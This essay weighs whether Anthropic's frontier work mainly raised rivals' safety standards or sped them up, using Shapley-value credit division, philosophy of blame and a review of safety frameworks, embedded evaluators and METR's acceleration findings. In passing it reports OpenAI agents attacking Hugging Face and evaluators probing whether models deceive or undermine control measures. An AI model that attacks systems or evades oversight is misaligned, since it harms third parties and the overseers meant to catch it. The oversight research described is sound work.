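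On this reading Anthropic would have pulled rivals toward stronger safeguards without accelerating them, so a defender needs good evidence for it. The defender would have to show that rivals' launch dates, testing times and spending on computing hardly changed in response to Anthropic's releases, while their safeguards did. They would also have to separate Anthropic's influence from that of Google, investors and governments. Dubach suggests watching whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities. That would help show where the industry is heading, but both could spread quickly for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

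Amodei doesn't fully hold this view, since he accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. The view also has an internal problem, because many safeguards take time. A company that tests a model for three more weeks may have to launch it three weeks later. If rivals never change their pace in response, they will copy only the safeguards that don't delay them, which may rule out longer testing.

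"They will race anyway" can mean that rivals would still race without Anthropic, or that they would race just as fast. The first claim is nearly certain, and it is enough to explain why someone might want a careful company at the frontier. But Anthropic needs the second claim, which is less certain, to say that it hasn't accelerated anyone.

Rivals might also speed up when Anthropic takes the lead but fail to slow down when it pauses. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. If so, joining the race adds speed that leaving it can't remove. That is a decent reason for Anthropic to stay, but it would also have been a reason to hesitate before joining. Starting may have done harm even if stopping now wouldn't undo it.

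Anthropic doesn't treat its rivals' pace as completely fixed, though. An appendix to the same policy lists commitments that depend on what competitors do. For example, if Anthropic had a highly capable model and a clear lead, it would delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer believed its lead was significant. Anthropic hopes such commitments may help avoid a race to the bottom if other developers also show that they are putting safety first, a hope that would make little sense if nothing could make them hold back.

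Rivals can follow a bad example too. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's new risk reports but worries that they will use Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An accurate estimate of the pull has to subtract any such weakening. The 2 points in the invented example might be 2.5 points of better practice minus 0.5 points of weakened commitments.

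### When somebody else would have done the same

People who say a company "would have done it anyway" sometimes mean that another competitor would have pushed it to. Suppose Google's progress would have put OpenAI under exactly as much pressure as Anthropic's did. Removing either Anthropic or Google alone would then leave the pressure on OpenAI unchanged. If we measure each company's effect by comparing the world with and without it, neither company hurried OpenAI.

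Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives a starker example. Ten people each reproduce GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage. If any one of the ten had held back, the other nine would still have caused it, so by the with-and-without test, none of them did any harm.

The test can remove credit as well as blame. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so by this test neither gets any credit for it. An entrant that uses the test to excuse its rivals' haste also has to apply it to their safety policies. If a government or another developer would soon have prompted the same policies, the entrant can claim only the benefit of having them earlier.

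The with-and-without test sometimes assigns too much credit. Sempere imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project would fail if either donor withdrew, so each can claim all 15 units, for a total of 30. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), who study problems like climate change in which many people's decisions interact, warn that assessments of such cases can assign too little responsibility or too much.

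### Dividing an effect into shares

Sempere's solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Imagine the participants arriving one at a time, and note how much the result changes when a particular one arrives. Do this for every possible order of arrival and take the average. In symbols, participant i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

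where n is the number of participants, |S| is the number of people in a group S, and v(S) is the result that group would produce by itself. The sum covers every group that doesn't include i.

The shares always add up to the whole result. Participants who make the same difference get equal shares, and someone who never makes a difference gets nothing. So Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, and each person who released GPT-2 gets a tenth of the blame for the damage. If a result has two parts, a participant's total share is the sum of their shares of the parts, so we can calculate the pull and the acceleration separately.

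Suppose the acceleration in the invented example needs both the entrant and a rival that responds to it. The entrant adds nothing if it arrives first and the full 1.5 points if it arrives second. Averaging the two orders gives the entrant 0.75 points of harm, and the rival gets the same.

Suppose the pull also needs a regulator, because the rival improved only after the entrant had shown that a practice worked and the regulator had required it. The entrant arrives last in a third of the possible orders, so its share of the 2 points is about 0.67. That is less than its harm of 0.75, so the same rule turns a net gain of half a point into a net loss of about 0.08.

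If Google could have hurried the rival just as well, the entrant's share of the acceleration falls from 0.75 to 0.25 points. So under this rule, the entrant's share of the harm is smaller if somebody else would have applied the pressure, but it falls to zero only if the rival would have gone just as fast with no pressure from anyone.

### Whether to divide responsibility this way

An entrant that stayed out because its share was slightly negative would leave everyone facing a 10% risk instead of 9.5%. The with-and-without comparison therefore seems better in this case for deciding whether to join.

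Sempere argues that shares often lead to better decisions, and his donors show why. Suppose each could instead fund a separate project worth 10 units. If each counts all 15 units of the joint project as their own effect, both choose it, and together they do 15 units of good. If each counts only their share of 7.5 units, both choose the separate projects and together do 20. But if Bob has already paid for the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice should join him, since she adds 15 units that way instead of 10. Shares give the same answer only if we treat Bob's payment as fixed. Whether an entrant should treat its rivals' racing as fixed depends on whether they will race whatever it does.

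Shares also depend on how we count the participants. Sempere describes a charity whose reminders lead another 500,000 people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000 people. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share is about 45,000.

We can do the same to the entrant's rival by counting its executives, board and investors separately, and supposing that all three had to agree both to hurry and to adopt the safeguards. The entrant's share of the acceleration then falls to 0.375 and its share of the pull to 0.4. Its small loss becomes an even smaller gain, even though only our way of counting its rival has changed.

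In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) outlines a theorem that every rule for assigning value has some unsatisfactory consequence, much as Kenneth Arrow showed for voting systems. Sempere still thinks Shapley values are a good working solution, but concludes that we have to choose which faults to accept.

Dividing blame in this way seems hard to accept because the shares must add up to a fixed total, an assumption Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy. Someone who had released GPT-2 alone would have been responsible for all the damage. If nine others had done the same, that person's share would have been a tenth, although they would have behaved no better.

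Shares make more sense when there is a fixed amount to divide, such as a bill for compensation. They could also stop several organizations from each claiming full credit for the same improvement. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a regulator each reported removing the same 2 points of risk, someone adding up the reports would think risk had fallen by 6 points.

### Risks that have not yet done any harm

A rival's new safety policy is public, but an extra 1.5 percentage points of risk can't be seen unless something goes wrong. An entrant may therefore be tempted to list the policies it has inspired and ask its critics to name a catastrophe it has caused.

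Counting a safety policy because it lowers risk, but counting haste only once it causes harm, compares a change in risk with an outcome. The policy only makes a catastrophe less likely, and haste only makes one more likely. If we count the policy before it has prevented anything, we should also count haste that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

Imagine a thousand copies of the invented world. Without the entrant, 100 of them would end in catastrophe. The entrant prevents catastrophe in 20 of these, but its effect on rivals causes it in 15 of the other 900, so 95 end in catastrophe. The entrant made the difference in only 20 of the remaining 905, and people in those 20 could not know this. People in any of the 905 might still conclude that the critics had worried too much.

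Amodei reasons about risk this way when he discusses OpenAI's agents. He writes that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage, though the attack on Hugging Face is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. If we should judge OpenAI's incident by what it might have led to, we should judge Anthropic's acceleration of OpenAI the same way. Discussing the danger of biological weapons in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz observes that people relax further every time nothing happens.

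Nobody knows the real numbers. Heitzig and Hiller distinguish risk, which people can quantify, from ambiguity, which they can't, and the chance of an AI catastrophe involves a lot of ambiguity. An honest entrant would probably have to give ranges. If its pull removes between 1 and 2.5 points of risk and its acceleration adds between 0.5 and 3, the net effect could be anything from 2 points less risk to 2 points more. An entrant that quotes the top of the first range and the bottom of the second is still choosing the figures that make it look best.

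### Talbert's case against counting outcomes

The philosopher Matthew Talbert agrees with Khoury that outcomes make no difference to how much blame someone deserves. In *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* (2024), he argues that people deserve blame when it is fitting to resent them, and that resentment is fitting when they have failed to show others proper regard. A bad outcome may draw our attention to such a failure, but it doesn't make the failure worse.

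Talbert discusses an example in which a man sees a child drowning, thinks he could easily save him, and decides not to, and the child dies. The man doesn't know that the water is full of sharks, which would have stopped him from reaching the child. Talbert agrees that the man isn't responsible for the death, since the child would have died anyway. But learning about the sharks gives us no reason to think better of the man.

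An entrant's claim that its rivals would have raced anyway can work like the sharks. Suppose an entrant expected to speed up its rivals and didn't care, then learned that they had already been going as fast as they could. It didn't speed them up, so it did no harm in that way, but on Talbert's view it deserves as much blame as if it had. An entrant that had good evidence beforehand that its rivals couldn't go any faster is in a better position, because it wasn't ignoring a danger to anyone.

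Talbert also rejects dividing blame by the number of people involved. Sara Bernstein imagines 100 assassins who each press a button, any one of which would have killed the victim. She expects most people to feel that the number of assassins makes each one less responsible. Talbert thinks each assassin's blame depends on that assassin's own motives and intentions, however many others press buttons.

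His reasoning applies to praise as well, because he holds that outcomes never in themselves reflect well or badly on anyone. An entrant that used this reasoning to avoid extra blame for a rival's catastrophe would also have to give up any extra praise for the rival's better safety tests, as it would under Khoury's view.

This is harder to accept about praise than about blame. If two chemists work equally hard for equally good reasons and one discovers a vaccine, people thank the one who succeeded. Talbert could reply that we can be glad of what the successful chemist did without thinking her a better person than her colleague. But companies that talk about their influence on an industry usually want the kind of credit that goes to the successful chemist.

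Even if Talbert is right, the size of the two effects still matters to anyone deciding whether an entrant should join or stay. Talbert also allows that someone who knowingly causes harm may have to compensate the victims, even though causing it didn't make that person more blameworthy. And the way a company measures its effects can show a lack of regard for others. If an entrant knowingly counts its benefits from the 12% world and leaves out its rivals' haste, it is hiding part of the danger from the people who have to live with it. On Talbert's view, those people could fairly resent that even if the catastrophe never came.

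## What the record shows about rivals' responses

Four questions help test whether Anthropic made OpenAI more careful or hastier. Did OpenAI change after Anthropic acted? Did it give Anthropic as a reason? Could Anthropic plausibly have influenced it? Could something else have produced the same change?

A rival that makes a change soon after the developer does may have copied it, or both may have responded to the same outside pressure. Asking the rival would help, but companies don't always like to admit their reasons. A company would rather credit a new safety practice to its own principles than to a competitor, and it would rather not admit to hurrying at all. So rivals' public statements probably understate both how much the developer has raised their safety standards and how much it has sped up their work, and they probably understate the speeding up more.

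### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its similar Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta didn't publish its framework until February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. Amodei's claim that others followed within a few months fits OpenAI well, Google less well and Meta hardly at all.

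The documents are similar. Each names dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. In December 2025, METR published an updated survey of the elements these policies share. Any rival could read Anthropic's policy online, so copying it would have been easy.

But governments were also asking companies for safety frameworks. Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to set out their policies for scaling responsibly. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before a third, in Paris the following February. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, which had made the promise, published its framework about a week before the Paris summit.

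On timing alone, the summits explain Google's and Meta's frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. But Anthropic may still have influenced them, partly through governments. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who has supported teams at the research programme AI Safety Camp, wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had successfully lobbied British and American officials for policies of this kind. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic develop its policy and was urging other developers to write their own, so it also deserves some of the credit.

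A reasonable guess is that Anthropic led OpenAI to release its framework some months earlier and influenced the form of all the others. How responsible it is for Meta's framework depends on whether governments would have asked companies for frameworks if they had no working example to show them, which nobody knows.

Ellen accepts that Anthropic helped to spread these frameworks but criticizes the company for it. He thinks Anthropic presented minimal voluntary policies as good enough for now, and so delayed when AI companies would have to meet the standards of established safety engineering. A maker of medical devices, for example, has to define what a product is for and test it for that purpose before selling it. Some policy specialists Ellen knew were worried enough to travel abroad to argue against the frameworks.

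Paul Christiano, then a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, supported such policies but said they were no substitute for regulation. Events in California partly support him. Voluntary frameworks didn't prevent the state from passing SB 53, which now requires large developers to publish a safety framework but doesn't settle how demanding it has to be. But Ellen can point out that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken SB 1047, an earlier and tougher Californian bill, by removing provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred.

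### How competition changed Anthropic's own policy

Companies have also loosened some of their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if others did not, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the change by pointing to competitors.

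GovAI worried that other companies would follow suit, and critics also doubted how firm the policy had ever been. Some readers of Ellen's essay raised this with an Anthropic employee, who had said that a severe or wilful violation of the policy would be a reason to resign. One reader granted that Anthropic had followed its own procedure for making changes, but asked what would count as a violation if the company was always likely to rewrite the policy once it became too burdensome.

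This case passes most of the checks. Anthropic's change came ten months after OpenAI had made its own requirements depend on what rivals did. Anthropic named competition as a reason, and competition would plausibly make a promise to pause harder to keep. But a company that drops a promise has good reason to blame others, so Anthropic may simply have wanted more freedom and used its competitors as a respectable excuse.

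Even so, this is probably the best-documented case of a frontier developer weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals. It also helps Anthropic's critics, which Kaplan can't have intended. If competition can weaken a promise at a company whose founders left OpenAI over safety, it can presumably do the same at OpenAI, and Anthropic is a large part of the competition OpenAI faces. But the case doesn't show that anyone sped up. Anthropic wasn't pausing before the revision, and nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise when the time came.

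### Outside evaluators

Events moved much faster in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, dates the matching pledge by OpenAI's Sam Altman to 12 September, the weekend when Amodei's essay appeared, and describes it as a response to Anthropic's. Altman used nearly the same words, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The ​timing and wording make it unlikely that he was about to make this pledge anyway.

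OpenAI had another strong reason to make its promise, because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions both the alarm over the attack and Anthropic's announcement as background to Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the attack made embedded evaluators attractive. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier in development, when only someone working inside the company could have caught it. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems, had already spent a couple of months preparing for such work, and other researchers had been criticising tests of finished models for years.

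OpenAI also had earlier experience with outside testing. Its *strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's support for independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released six months before Anthropic's scaling policy. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. So Anthropic can't take credit for introducing OpenAI to outside testing, but it may have influenced the timing and the higher standard of giving testers access like an employee's.

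The White House then gave companies another reason to act, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. The update, published on 15 October, announced that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its findings. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

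A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors would study how OpenAI's models behave during training and internal use, and whether its monitoring would catch misbehaviour. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the means of controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

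This was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

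Mowshowitz notices that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. That is some evidence against Anthropic's influence, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to cite the accord instead, since the programme plausibly meets the accord and clearly falls short of the pledge. Mowshowitz is still pleased with the programme, because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to act.

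Most likely, Anthropic strongly influenced what Altman promised, while the accord and the aftermath of the attack had more effect on what OpenAI delivered. Anthropic's example may also have helped critics. Von Arx's complaint that nobody would treat a real employee like this was possible only because Altman had publicly adopted Anthropic's standard. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Anthropic's share of the credit therefore depends partly on what the assessors find and what OpenAI does about it.

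### What the founders did before Anthropic

Ellen's main charge is that Anthropic's founders accelerated AI before starting the company. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In January 2020, he and three other future founders published work on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Amodei had also worked with Christiano on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their behaviour that later made chatbots much more useful. Ellen thinks the GPT-3 paper reads like the start of a recipe for making AI more capable.

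Ellen doubts the obvious defence, that somebody else would soon have done the same. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he argues that no other company was ready to train language models on text at that scale. Even after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, failed to persuade the company's executives to invest much more in such models. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he gives Amodei's group much of the responsibility.

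If he is right, the founders helped to create the race they later said a careful company had to join. But GPT-3 would exist without Anthropic, so it can't count towards the acceleration Anthropic caused. It is more relevant to how far we should trust the founders' judgment about what speeds up a field.

Ellen's evidence about Google suggests that nobody else was about to build GPT-3, but also that GPT-3 didn't hurry Google's executives very much. They declared a "code red" only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, Amodei's group had already left OpenAI and was holding back the first Claude.

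Ellen makes a separate case about Anthropic itself. Its early statements had given him the impression that it wouldn't release models much more capable than its competitors', and he was dismayed when a leaked pitch to investors in 2023 revealed more ambitious plans. One reader recalled that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees told the reader that this was more of a strategic priority at the time than a commitment. Ellen conceded in 2025 that Anthropic's products had not gone far beyond the state of the art, and that it had been less reckless than OpenAI. The first concession is out of date because Anthropic now leads the race.

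He got some sharp replies:

- An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 thought many of the factual claims were wrong, did not consider Hao a reliable source on the company, and found the essay too one-sided to answer in detail.
- One of the first investors replied that the founders would have raised the money anyway, probably from ordinary venture capitalists. He couldn't see that a world in which he had declined was obviously better, though he admitted to being unsure whether his money had done good or harm.
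- Another reader argued that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, the main result is that the people who do build it worry less. Any delay would be a smaller effect, and in his view not worth the price.

The employee may well know things that outsiders don't, but outsiders can't check a general denial. The investor has a decent defence of his own decision, but it does little for Anthropic. If the company would have found the money anyway, its effect on rivals would have been much the same whoever paid. The last reply is the most interesting because it accepts that safety-minded researchers may speed things up but disputes how much that matters. Ellen would answer that the delay could have been years.

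### What rivals have said about hurrying

Google declared a code red and changed its plans soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it more or less said why. A critic of Anthropic would need the same kind of evidence about Claude. The episode shows that frontier companies speed up when a competitor surprises them, which makes it likely that Claude has had the same effect, but it doesn't show when or by how much.

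Similar evidence about Claude is much thinner, and Zarkesh's letter contains none. No frontier company seems to have announced that it shortened its safety tests or brought forward a launch because of Claude, though such an announcement would be surprising. Spending is public but hard to interpret. OpenAI might order more chips because Anthropic has overtaken it, because Google has, or because its own customers want more than it can supply.

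The best testimony comes from Anthropic. It listed the acceleration among the downsides of its work, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Its conduct points the same way. When METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic therefore believes that rivals would move faster if they knew more about its methods. (Its shareholders would also prefer to keep them secret.)

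The record has better evidence for particular cases in which Anthropic led rivals to adopt safety practices than for cases in which it sped them up, but that doesn't mean the first effect is larger. A company usually announces a new safety practice, and people can compare the date with Anthropic's, but a decision to cut a month from testing may appear only in a private message or a revised calendar.

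Investigators could look for those records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to learn what it knows. OpenAI's and Google's launch schedules would be more useful for the question of acceleration. If planned dates regularly moved earlier in the weeks after a Claude release, and moved less after equally impressive releases by other companies, Anthropic would struggle to deny its part. If the dates never moved, Zarkesh would have to rely on slower routes such as investment.

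### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside study of speed at any of these companies, and people on both sides will be tempted to use it. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined data on Anthropic's models (including unreleased ones), computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Their estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-defined tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

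The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica also notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

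The finding matters for Anthropic's own promises. Its policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's published report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the full version. Days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

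In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The August report, in which Anthropic acknowledged speeding up others, may therefore have understated how fast Anthropic itself was moving.

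None of this yet shows how Anthropic affected other developers. Suppose OpenAI's progress had also doubled over the same period. Anthropic's lead might have frightened OpenAI into working faster, but METR's findings suggest another explanation. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up. OpenAI also has capable AI. If its researchers began using it in the same way at about the same time, both companies would speed up even if neither was reacting to the other.

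So METR's report makes it harder to infer acceleration from rivals' speed alone. It is also compatible with a less obvious kind of acceleration, in which developers that distil Claude or use it in their own AI research would benefit from a better Claude whether or not they felt competitive pressure. Measuring this would require finding out how much of the AI assistance at other companies comes from Claude and how much from their own models.

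A rival's response may also take time to appear. A company that orders a data centre because Claude has overtaken it may wait a year or more to train anything there, so a study of the past few months could miss much of the effect. METR's report, however, may help to restrain the field. NPR reports that it led to calls for new regulation of AI that builds its own successors. But the same findings could encourage a competitor to try harder to automate its research, which is presumably one reason Anthropic removed so much of the detail.

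The table gives the effect that someone has claimed, or might claim, in each episode and how well the evidence supports it.

| Episode | Effect claimed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, 2023–24 | Upward pull | Moderate. The order and the resemblance fit, but governments were asking for the same thing. |
| Meta publishes its framework, 2025 | Upward pull | Weak for direct copying. The Paris deadline explains the date better. |
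| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Rivals weaken an entrant's commitments | Fairly strong. Anthropic gave competition as a reason, though a convenient one. |
| Altman promises employee-like access for evaluators, September 2026 | Upward pull | Strong on timing and wording. The Hugging Face attack also contributed. |
| OpenAI begins its pilot with four assessors, November 2026 | Upward pull | Moderate. OpenAI credits the White House accord, and the access is narrower than Altman promised. |
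| Anthropic's founders develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI | Acceleration before Anthropic existed | Moderate for the founders' effect on the field, but no evidence of Anthropic's own effect. |
| Google declares a code red after ChatGPT | Acceleration by OpenAI | Strong, and indirect support for the idea that Claude hurries rivals. |
| Claude changes rivals' schedules, spending or safety tests | Acceleration | Moderate that it happens, since Anthropic concedes it. Weak on how much, or in which cases. |
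| Anthropic's progress roughly doubles in speed, 2026 | Sometimes taken as acceleration of rivals | Fairly strong for Anthropic's own speed. Very weak for its effect on rivals. |
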